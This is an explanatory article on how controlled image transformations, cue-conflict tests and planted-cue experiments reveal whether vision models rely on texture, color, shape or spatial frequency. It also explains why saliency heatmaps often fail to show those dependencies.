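# Controlled Image Transformations as Tests of What a Vision Model Relies On: Texture, Color and Spatial Frequency

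## What is being tested: shape, texture, color and frequency in vision models

A controlled image transformation changes one property of a picture, such as its color, surface pattern or fine detail, and leaves the others as nearly intact as possible. Researchers apply these transformations to the inputs of vision models and record how the predictions change, to find out which properties the predictions depend on. They cannot learn this from accuracy alone, because a model can label photographs correctly for reasons its users would not expect.

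The best-known illustration comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on three pictures. For a close-up of elephant skin, showing no trunk, ears or legs, the model's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 81.4%. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, it was "tabby cat", at 71.1%. The third picture was the cat with the elephant's skin, made by style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. People still call it a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. The second and third answers were the same, in the same order, as for the elephant skin alone. All the other labels, including the cats, together received about 0.1%.

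Ordinary test photographs would hardly reveal a model's reliance on texture, since real elephants have elephant skin and a model that identifies them by skin gets them right. The model can fail when one animal's skin resembles another's. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, give the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkles look more like an elephant's hide than like fur. They describe reliance on texture as shortcut learning, in which a model uses a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one it was meant to learn.

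### The models

An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested networks with a typical format. They take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers at three color values per pixel, and output 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Training adjusts a network's internal parameters until the correct labels score highly on the training images, but it doesn't specify which property of an image the network should rely on.

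ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN slides small filters across the image, applying the same filter at every position. Each filter is a small grid of learned numbers that responds strongly where the pixels under it match a certain pattern. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* contrasts this with a "dense" network, in which every unit connects to every pixel. If the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way, a dense network would perform exactly as before, because its design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors. It would also have to learn to recognize cats in the bottom-left corner separately from cats at the top. Later layers of a CNN filter the outputs of earlier ones, so each unit draws on a progressively larger region of the image.

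A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for an image of the size above. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers of attention, an operation that mixes information between patches. Even the first layer can combine information from any two patches, whereas the early layers of a CNN combine only nearby pixels.

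Vision-language models learn from images and text. Some, such as CLIP, convert a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measure how well the lists match. To classify a picture, a user supplies captions like "a photo of a cat" and takes the best match. Others feed the picture into a language model, which answers questions about it in text. A transformation test works on both kinds because it needs only the model's input and output.

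### Shape, texture and color

A cue is any property of an image that carries information about the label. Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" for properties of the pictured object and "feature" for what a network has learned, but many later papers drop this distinction. Most of the research concerns shape, texture and color, and researchers disagree about the boundaries between the three.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define shape as the information in an image's contours and spatial arrangement. Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the layout of its parts, and local shape is the form of individual parts, such as an ear or a wheel. Local shape matters because outlines are often ambiguous. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that an iPod and a comic book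 are both rectangles, distinguished by their inner structure. Geirhos and colleagues likewise define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, and they call the outer contour alone the silhouette.

Texture is, roughly, a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur or brick. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that measurements of brightness variation are about the same in different parts of the region. By this definition, a wall of many bottles is a texture, though a single bottle is not. Kim and colleagues require a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, such as honeycomb. Burgert and colleagues use a broader definition that includes fine-grained surface detail and rapid local variation as well as repetition.

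The two definitions can classify the same feature differently. The numerals on a clock face are fine detail, so a test built on the Burgert definition may well remove them as texture, but Kim and colleagues would count them as local shape because they do not repeat as a pattern. Two studies can therefore report opposite findings about "texture" even when they agree about what is in the images.

Color is the easiest cue to define. It is the chromatic information in an image, regardless of where it appears or what pattern it forms. But it rarely appears without shape or texture. A leopard's spots have contours, repeat, and differ in color from the surrounding coat, so one patch contains all three cues. Elephant skin is both gray and wrinkled, and the transfer to the cat carried over both properties. These working definitions overlap, but they are good enough for designing a test.

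### Spatial frequency

It is also possible to describe a photograph without mentioning objects or surfaces at all, as a sum of waves. The building block is the grating, an image of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland write a grating with upright stripes as

$$f(x,y) = f_{\text{mean}} + A \sin\left(\frac{2\pi}{N}ux + \theta\right)$$

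Here $N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $f_{\text{mean}}$ is its average gray level. The spatial frequency $u$, in cycles per image, is the number of complete cycles across the width, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe. The amplitude $A$ sets the contrast between light and dark. Changing the phase $\theta$ shifts the stripes sideways without changing their spacing or contrast.

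On an image 224 pixels wide, a grating of 7 cycles per image repeats every 32 pixels, and one of 56 cycles repeats every 4 pixels, or 0.25 cycles per pixel. The finest upright grating possible at this width has 112 cycles, with light and dark pixels alternating. Sampling a finer pattern on that grid produces aliasing, a false coarser pattern like the ripples on brick walls in badly reduced photographs. Researchers often divide the frequency range into octaves, each a doubling of frequency. Subramanian and colleagues use seven one-octave bands, centered at 1.75, 3.5, 7 and so on up to 112 cycles per image.

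The Fourier transform finds the gratings that add up to a given image. For a square grayscale image with brightness $f[m,n]$ at each pixel, it computes

$$F[p,q] = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} f[m,n]\, e^{-i2\pi(pm+qn)/N}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies in the two directions, and together they also fix the tilt of the stripes. Each $F[p,q]$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the amplitude of that grating (up to a constant factor) and whose angle gives its phase. The entry at zero frequency records the average brightness. An inverse transform rebuilds the original image, and, as Nayar (2022), in *Image Processing II*, notes, the trip in either direction loses no information. For a color image one does the same to each color channel.

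Amplitudes record how much of each grating an image contains, and phases record how the gratings line up. Most of what people recognize in an image depends on the phases. Nayar demonstrates this with a portrait of Marilyn Monroe, which becomes unrecognizable when its amplitudes are kept but all its phases are set to zero. Monroe is still easy to recognize when the phases are kept and the amplitudes are replaced by an average from other natural images. *Phase information in the recognition of natural images* (2002) describes combining the amplitudes of a flower image with the phases of a tank image, which people usually see as a tank. Amplitudes can matter more than phases when an image is a texture whose amplitudes are concentrated at a few frequencies, as in regular patterns, according to *Amplitude swapping*, the documentation for a piece of image software.

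Once an image is in this form, it is simple to filter. A low-pass filter keeps only the gratings below a chosen frequency, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter keeps only those above a chosen frequency, which flattens areas of even brightness but preserves edges and fine detail. A band-pass filter keeps a range in between. A filter that cuts off abruptly leaves visible artifacts, so many people use a gradual one. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, is a gradual low-pass filter. The wider the area it averages over, the more high frequencies it removes.

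Spatial frequency describes scale, and both shapes and textures occur at many scales, so high frequency is not equivalent to texture, nor low frequency to shape. A sharp edge contains frequencies from low to high, so the outline of a cat stays quite visible after a high-pass filter. Texture can also survive a low-pass filter. Suppose a zebra fills a 224-pixel image and its dark and light stripes are each 16 pixels wide. The pattern repeats every 32 pixels, or 7 cycles per image. A low-pass filter that removes everything above 14 cycles per image will erase the grain of the coat and soften the borders of the stripes, but the stripes will remain.

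### Heatmaps and interventions

The most common way to explain a single prediction is a heatmap, or saliency map, which scores how much each pixel or region of the image contributed. One family of methods gets the scores from gradients. These methods compute how much the score of the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and draw the most sensitive pixels brightest (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Another family starts from activations, the responses of units inside the network. Its best-known member, *Grad-CAM* (2016), usually works at the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse map of where some learned pattern occurred. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Perturbation methods,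 which use no gradients, cover parts of the image, run the model again and score each part by its effect on the output. One such method, RISE, adds up many masks, each weighted by the model's score for the masked image. All three kinds of method score locations, and *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that the user still has to interpret what matters about the highlighted pixels.

Controlled transformations test whether a model relies on a particular property. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's outline, wrinkles, grayness and grassy background all appear together, so a correct answer is compatible with reliance on any of them, and more correct answers don't show which. The test is to change one property, hold the others fixed, and compare the model's output with its output for the original. If the model still answers "elephant" when the color is removed but fails when the wrinkles are, that is evidence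 that it relies on the wrinkles. Holding the other properties fixed is difficult because the cues overlap. Blurring the wrinkles, for example, also blurs the edge of the ear.

### Present, used, preferred

People who say that a model "uses texture" may mean any of three things, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

They may mean that texture is informative in the data. This is a fact about the images and their labels, independent of any model. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call it predictivity, meaning how reliably a cue indicates the label. They separate it from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the cue, because models do not necessarily rely most on the most predictive cues. Suppose every triangle in a training set is red, every square is blue, and the task is to name the shape. A model could score perfectly using color, shape or a mixture of the two, and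 you couldn't tell which from the dataset. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) build artificial datasets in which different cues predict the label equally well, to study which cues a network uses.

Or they may mean that this particular trained model's predictions depend on texture. The degree to which predictions depend on a cue is usually called reliance. It is easily confused with a weaker property, which is that the network contains information about the cue. Hermann and Lampinen freeze a trained network and train a linear classifier to predict an object's color, shape or texture from the network's internal activations. If the classifier succeeds, those activations contain the information, but the network's final answer may not depend on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise separates information a system represents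 from information its later computations use. The usual way to tell the two apart is again to remove or change the information selectively and see whether the later computations change as expected.

The remaining meaning is preference, which is the cue a model follows when cues point to different labels. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preference from reliance, which it defines as how much successful recognition of ordinary images depends on a cue. Burgert and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that a model may follow one cue over another because it is more salient, even if it is not more predictive. The elephant-skinned cat tests preference, so it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary elephants ResNet-50 would miss if their skin were smooth.

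A toy example shows how far preference and reliance can diverge. A classifier gives a label five points for a matching texture and four for a matching outline, then picks the label with the most points, provided it has at least three. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", five points to four, so it prefers texture. Smoothing the fur off an ordinary cat still leaves four points from the outline, so the label is still "cat". By this measure the classifier does not rely on texture, because either cue is enough without the other. If the minimum rises from three points to eight, texture still has more weight than outline, but an ordinary cat, with its nine points, now loses its label when either cue is removed, so the classifier relies on both.

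## Why a heatmap of a texture-reliant model still covers the whole object

Two classifiers might both label a photograph "elephant", one because of the wrinkled skin and the other because of the gray color. Wrinkles and grayness occupy the same pixels, so even a heatmap that located the evidence perfectly would mark the elephant's body in both cases, and viewers couldn't tell the classifiers apart. A third classifier that relied on the outline should give a slightly different map, bright along the body's border and dim in the middle. In practice, the way common methods build their maps can remove even that difference.

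People who develop heatmap methods often treat coverage of the object as a sign of quality. One evaluation in *Grad-CAM* drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the annotated box around the object. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) still compares methods by how much of the attribution falls inside the object's boundary. It reports that its own method keeps most of the attribution there for a Yorkshire terrier, an artichoke and a whiskey jug, while three rivals spread it into the background. The terrier's coat, color and outline all fall inside that boundary, so a method can score high whichever of them the model relies on.

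*Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps* (2019) found the same problem with models that rate how scenic a landscape photograph is. It compared an ordinary model with one that also predicts named attributes, such as "rugged", "ocean" and "metal". The two models' maps distributed the scenic value over the image in similar ways, but when the ordinary model gave a wrong rating, its map did not make clear which elements had caused the error. The named attributes helped in some of these cases by adding information about what was at each location.

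### A grid of 49 numbers

Grad-CAM maps have very low resolution. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses ResNet-50, lists the size of the network's last set of feature maps as 7 by 7 by 2,048. That means 2,048 channels, each a grid of 49 cells. For a 224-pixel image, one cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. In symbols, Grad-CAM's weighted sum of the channels is

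$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $\alpha_k$ is the channel's weight, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Software then enlarges the 49 results to 50,176 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the nearest cells. The smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures come from this enlargement, and they contain no detail that was missing from the grid.

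Most textures are finer than one cell. The zebra in the earlier example, with stripes 16 pixels wide, has one dark and one light stripe per cell. An outline a few pixels thick shares its cells with the skin beside it. Each unit at this depth also takes input from a region much larger than its own cell, so a unit in the middle of the body can respond to the outline.

The sum over $k$ also removes information about how much each channel contributed, which might have helped to distinguish texture from shape. Suppose one channel responds to wrinkles and another to the curve of a trunk. A cell with a weighted response of 3 from the first and 0 from the second gets the same value as a cell with 0 from the first and 3 from the second.

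*Grad-CAM* acknowledges part of this with a picture of a cat and a dog. The map finds the cat easily, but its resolution is too low to show why the network answered "tiger cat" and not some other cat. The paper proposes multiplying the enlarged map by a sharper picture from another method, guided backpropagation. The product shows stripes, pointy ears and eyes, which look like the reasons a person would give for the label. Whether it is evidence that the network used those features depends on where the sharp detail comes from.

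### Maps that trace edges

Much of the heatmap comes from the photograph. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compared three methods that work backward from a class score to the pixels but treat ReLU units differently. The plain gradient blocks the backward signal at every unit that was inactive when the network processed the image. DeconvNet, or deconvolution, blocks the signal wherever it is negative. Guided backpropagation does both.

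Nie and colleagues analyzed a small convolutional network with random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the class chosen. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colors, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The plain gradient of the same network looks like random noise, as expected of an untrained network.

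They also tried the methods on VGG-16, a trained CNN, with a photograph of a tabby cat. When they replaced the top class's score with the scores of randomly chosen classes, the plain gradient changed greatly, but the other two pictures barely changed. Guided backpropagation would probably show the tiger cat's stripes whether or not they mattered for "tiger cat", so their appearance in the combined map is weak evidence that the network relied on them.

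*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a general test for this fault, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the new map with the old. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that an edge detector's output can look coherent while having nothing to do with the decision. It applies the test to its own model and finds that the maps change a great deal, so the fault is avoidable. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the learned weights, which is not enough to identify the cue the model relies on.

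An edge detector responds to the small edges in a cat's fur as well as to its contours, so an edge-like heatmap that traces the contours doesn't show that the model recognized the cat by its shape. An edge detector also gives almost no response in a region of flat color, even if the model relies on that color.

### A model that measures only average color

A heatmap can also hide how a model uses color. The gradient of a color image has three values per pixel, and researchers usually merge them into one heatmap, commonly by adding or averaging their absolute values. Suppose one model's gradient at some pixel is +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue, a second model's is −1, +1 and 0, and a third's is two-thirds for every color. The first model responds to redness, the second to greenness and the third to brightness, but adding the absolute values gives 2 for all three.

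A toy model makes the consequences easy to calculate. It scores an image of $N$ pixels by its average color alone:

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_r r_i + w_g g_i + w_b b_i\right)$$

Here $r_i$, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the red, green and blue values of pixel $i$, from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that the gradient of a linear function is its weights. The gradient with respect to $r_i$ is therefore $w_r/N$, which does not depend on $i$ or on the image, so the gradient map is even for every photograph. The map is correct, since every pixel has the same influence, but a user who sees a blank rectangle learns nothing about color.

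Many heatmap methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values or do something similar. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the actual image. For a linear model, the gradient is constant along the path, so with a black baseline the result is exactly gradient times input.

The toy model now measures redness, with weights of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue. Its input is a picture of a white swan and a small red buoy on dark water. The swan's pixels are (1, 1, 1), the buoy's are (1, 0, 0) and the water's are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The table gives the values per pixel, in units of $1/N$.

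| | Swan | Buoy | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net contribution to the score | 0 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient, absolute values added | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, absolute values added | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The same, with dark stored as 1 and bright as 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |

The model has no access to shape, but the third row would appear on the screen as a bright swan, complete with neck and beak, like the map of a model that recognizes swans. The swan contributes nothing to the score, because its red and green cancel. It is bright in the map only because it is bright in the photograph. The last row uses the same picture and scoring rule but stores the numbers the other way round, so the weights change sign. In that map, the water is brightest and the swan is black.

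Keeping the signs when adding the three colors would give the first row, which correctly picks out the buoy. Even then, a user could not tell whether the model was responding to the color red or to the shape of a buoy. Two transformations would show that it was responding to color. Converting pictures to gray makes red equal to green, so the score becomes zero for every picture, while shuffling the pixels leaves the score unchanged.

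### BagNet: an exact map without global shape

Unlike the toy model, which is too simple, BagNet can classify photographs, and its maps are exact by construction. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it from ResNet-50 by replacing most of the 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. A 1-by-1 filter doesn't draw on neighboring pixels, so each unit in the last layer responds only to a small square patch of the image. The patch is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, and even the largest covers only about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

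BagNet converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into an amount of evidence for each class. The network averages the evidence over all patches and picks the class with the most. Because the final step is an average, the patch scores for a class form a heatmap that accounts for that class's entire score, without approximation or gradients. The average also ignores where the patches were. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle don't affect what the wheels contribute.

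In ten randomly chosen test images, most of the evidence still lay around the shapes of objects, or on predictive details such as the glowing borders of a carved pumpkin. For animals, eyes and legs were important. The maps showed almost no evidence in backgrounds, including the forest behind a deer. Someone who saw these maps without knowing how the network works could easily conclude that it recognizes whole objects, though it has no way to combine a deer's parts into a whole animal. The maps also don't separate texture from local shape, because a patch 33 pixels wide can hold an eye or a beak as well as a piece of fur.

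The patches were more informative than the heatmaps. Brendel and Bethge collected the patches with the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding the fish up. For book jackets they showed text, which explains why the network confused book jackets with printed T-shirts. The network also labeled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith", and the top patches showed the apple-like edges of pieces of green cucumber. A heatmap would have highlighted the cucumber, but the patches also show its resemblance to an apple. Someone still has to guess whether the color or the curved edge mattered more.

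A further experiment compared BagNet's maps with four standard kinds of heatmap. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that each map ranked highest, about 13% of the image, and measured how far an ordinary network's probability for its top class fell. A better map should produce a larger fall. ResNet-50's average probability fell to 0.263 with the map from the 17-pixel BagNet, but only to between 0.379 and 0.545 with the standard maps computed from ResNet-50 itself. BagNet's map was therefore a better guide to where ResNet-50's evidence lay.

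Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that the networks use similar strategies. The evidence is suggestive, but two models can use the same regions differently. Their paper also found that deeper networks have stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, which a BagNet cannot have. Burgert and colleagues later concluded that ordinary CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

### Planted blur, brightness and hue

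It is hard to show that a heatmap of an ordinary photograph is wrong, because nobody knows for certain what the model relied on. Several groups have avoided this problem by planting a cue in the training images. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks to separate them in pairs. Before training, they reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label, and then altered every image with a positive label. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

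The five alterations were a blur around the edges of the picture, a dimming of the center, a shift of hue within a vertical stripe, random pixel noise within a vertical stripe, and a small text watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one alteration and one pair of species, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. For those networks, they computed the share of each heatmap's total attribution that fell in the region where the alteration could occur. This share should have been close to 100%, whatever the region's size. If attribution were scattered at random, the share would roughly equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

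None of the five methods consistently came near 100%. The best was SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the pixels. On average, it put 69% of the attribution in regions that made up 40% of the image, or about three times as much per pixel inside the regions as outside. The other 31% went to places with no information about the label. Performance also varied with the type of cue. Rising accuracy during training meant that a network was relying more on the alteration. As accuracy rose, SHAP's share rose steadily for the watermark, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and alteration. Making the alterations more visible consistently improved results only for SHAP on watermarks.

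The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at marking the region where one was missing, although a network can use a watermark's absence as evidence for the negative label. Methods that cover parts of the image have difficulty with missing watermarks because they can hide a watermark but cannot add one.

Even a perfect score in this experiment would not have shown which property the model relied on. The hue shift and the pixel noise both occupied a vertical stripe, so the ideal heatmap would be a bright stripe whether the model relied on color or fine grain. Zhou and colleagues observe that someone who already suspects a particular artifact can compare the model's predictions on images with and without it. They recommend heatmaps for cases where nobody has thought of the artifact, and only after testing the heatmap method on models with planted cues.

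### A hospital tag and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, studied that situation with three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They treated a model as reliant if this rate was above 85%, and used models with rates below 10% for all the cues as the normal comparison. The rest of the study depends on this check, which is itself a controlled transformation.

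They then scored four gradient-based methods by the similarity between each heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the cue. The measure was structural similarity, for which 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. For the tag, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across tasks and methods. For the blurred background they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, which Adebayo and colleagues count as weak similarity at best. (The paper is not consistent here. Another table in its appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same measure on the bone-age blur models.)

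Adebayo and colleagues offer a limited defense of heatmaps, which the tag results support. A heatmap can help confirm that a model relies on a cue if the cue is visible and confined to one place, and the user already suspects it. The user also has to choose images that contain the cue and compute the map for the class associated with it. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray meets these conditions, since little else in that corner could explain a bright spot on the map. Fur on a cat doesn't meet them because too many other cues share its location.

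Heatmaps also produce false alarms, which weakens the defense. Adebayo and colleagues computed heatmaps of tagged images for normal models, whose predictions the tag did not affect, and these maps also marked the tag. With the plain gradient on dog breeds, similarity to the ideal tag map was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not.

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were told about possible spurious cues. Without any explanation of the model's predictions, the median rating of the cue-reliant model was 4 in both groups. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, it was 3 in both groups. The heatmaps seem to have made people more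 cautious, but not enough to reject the model, even when they had been told about possible spurious cues.

The only median below 3 came from people who had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user specifies with example images. Like a controlled transformation, it starts from a named property. But in the computational tests, it had trouble with the blurred background even when that was the concept being tested.

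### A watermark and a change of lightness

In a well-known success for heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) saw a photographer's watermark light up in the heatmap of a classifier that separated horses from cars, and found that the watermark was more common in one class than the other. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether it lit up because the model had learned to use it or because it was a conspicuous object in the picture.

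The study used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained small CNNs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent white logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the label. In the third, there was no logo. Performance was measured by AUROC, which here is 100 times the probability that a randomly chosen dog scores as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. Models from the first condition learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 92.3 on test images with the same link between logo and label, but 79.0 when the logo was equally common on both animals. Models from the second condition scored about 89 on every test set.

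Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps by five methods for every test image, with and without the logo. They divided the average importance of the logo's pixels by the average for the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means the heatmap gave the logo only average importance. These are the results for cat pictures with integrated gradients, next to those of a simple edge filter that uses no model.

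| Source of the map | Logo present | Logo absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the logo linked to dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Model trained with the logo unrelated to the label | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Model trained without the logo | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |

Across all three conditions, the presence of the logo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the logo had been linked to the label explained at most 3%. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but far too small to see in a single heatmap.

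Some of these maps are defensible because the logo may influence the calculation. A model trained on logos that predict nothing may still use the logo's pixels to cancel the logo's effect on the animal underneath. The high ratio in the third condition is not clearly an error either, since an unfamiliar logo slightly disturbs those models. Their AUROC falls from 89.8 on clean images to 87.1 when half the images carry the logo. But a user checking whether the model has learned a shortcut would still see a bright logo.

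Storing the colors the other way round, with 1 for dark and 0 for bright, had much the same effect as in the toy model, although the images would look identical on a screen. Clark and colleagues trained new networks on images in this format, and the networks classified about as well as before. Two of the five methods now gave the logo less importance than the same area without a logo, and integrated gradients did so in two of the three conditions.

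The experiment used only one simple type of CNN and default settings, and it did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient. It also took absolute values, which discards any difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat".

The second experiment is closer to the question of color and texture because the planted cue was not confined to one part of the image. Clark and colleagues converted 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter and lightened a quarter of each class, and in a third they gave every picture the same standard distribution of lightness. Models trained on the first set had an AUROC of 96.8 on similar images but 64.3 on test images where lightness was unrelated to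 the class, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. Models trained on the other two sets stayed between 87 and 90 throughout.

No bright region in a heatmap could reveal this shortcut, because lightness had changed across the entire image. Clark and colleagues therefore gave the methods a better chance of detecting it than they get in normal use, by keeping the three channels separate and measuring how much importance went to lightness compared with the average channel. A method that reflected what the models had learned should have given lightness more weight in the models that depended on it. For four of the five methods, the result depended mainly on the test picture. The lightness channel received more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever set the model had been trained on.

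Deconvolution was the exception. As desired, it gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures only for models trained with the link, but the effect was small. In the watermark experiment, the same method hardly distinguished a predictive logo from an irrelevant one (R² = .02), so it would be hard to know in advance when to trust it.

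## Choosing a test design and a way to score it

Clark and colleagues changed the test images to confirm that some of their models relied on lightness. For other transformation tests, researchers build images with conflicting cues or train new models on transformed images. A high score means something different in each of these three designs.

### Three designs

A suppression test weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy a fixed model keeps. For example, a researcher could convert a bird classifier's test photographs to gray and run them through the classifier without retraining it. The result shows how far the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on color.

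A cue-conflict test also uses a fixed model, but on images whose cues point to different classes, such as the elephant-skinned cat or a crow in the yellow and black of a goldfinch. If the model classifies the crow as a goldfinch, color influenced the prediction more than shape did. The standard benchmark has 1,280 cue-conflict images, which Kim and colleagues trace to 160 pictures for the shapes and 48 for the textures. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either cue, but this ratio has its own problems.

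A retraining test trains a new model on transformed images to see whether they still contain information about the label. If a new classifier learns to name birds from gray photographs almost as well as the original did from color ones, the gray photographs contain enough information for the task. The original classifier may still ignore that information, for example if it learned to identify birds by yellow feathers alone.

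| Design | Model and images | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Existing model, one cue weakened | How far does accuracy depend on the cue? |
| Cue conflict | Existing model, cues in disagreement | Which cue does the prediction follow? |
| Retraining | New model, trained and tested on transformed images | Is there enough information left to learn the label? |

The designs also differ in computing time. Burgert and colleagues needed between one and ten minutes to test a model on a dataset under suppression. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took them about ten days on a single graphics processor, and a retraining test needs a separate training run for each transformation at each strength. On small datasets, though, a run can take minutes.

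### Necessity and sufficiency

A cue is necessary to a model if accuracy falls when the cue is removed, and sufficient if accuracy holds when only that cue is left. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applies the same idea to single predictions. Its necessity test changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. Its sufficiency test fixes that feature, varies the rest and checks whether the output stays the same.

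A cue can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. The toy classifier described earlier had two versions. In the first, either texture or outline alone was enough to label an ordinary cat, so both cues were sufficient and neither was necessary. In the second, both were necessary and neither was sufficient. Someone who tested the first version by removing one cue at a time from the images would see no drop in accuracy, and might conclude that the classifier used neither cue. A suppression test that finds no drop therefore needs a second test that keeps the suppressed cue and removes the others.

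Burgert and colleagues ran such a companion test on ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, removing two of the three cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and almost gone with only color. Removing color alone had reduced accuracy only slightly, so for these models color was close to being neither necessary nor sufficient.

Sufficiency and necessity both come in degrees. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines them with a tolerance, ε. A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays, on average, within ε of the original when those features are kept and all the others are replaced with reference values. The set is necessary if replacing it brings the prediction within ε of a baseline, the model's average output when all features are replaced. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% when a cue is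 removed shows some dependence on that cue, but strict necessity would require accuracy to fall to about the level of guessing.

Restoring more of an image also does not necessarily make a prediction more stable. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) found a set of pixels that was enough for a classifier to predict "ladybug". Adding just 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the prediction to "adolescent newt (eft)", although the classifier labeled the whole photograph "ladybug".

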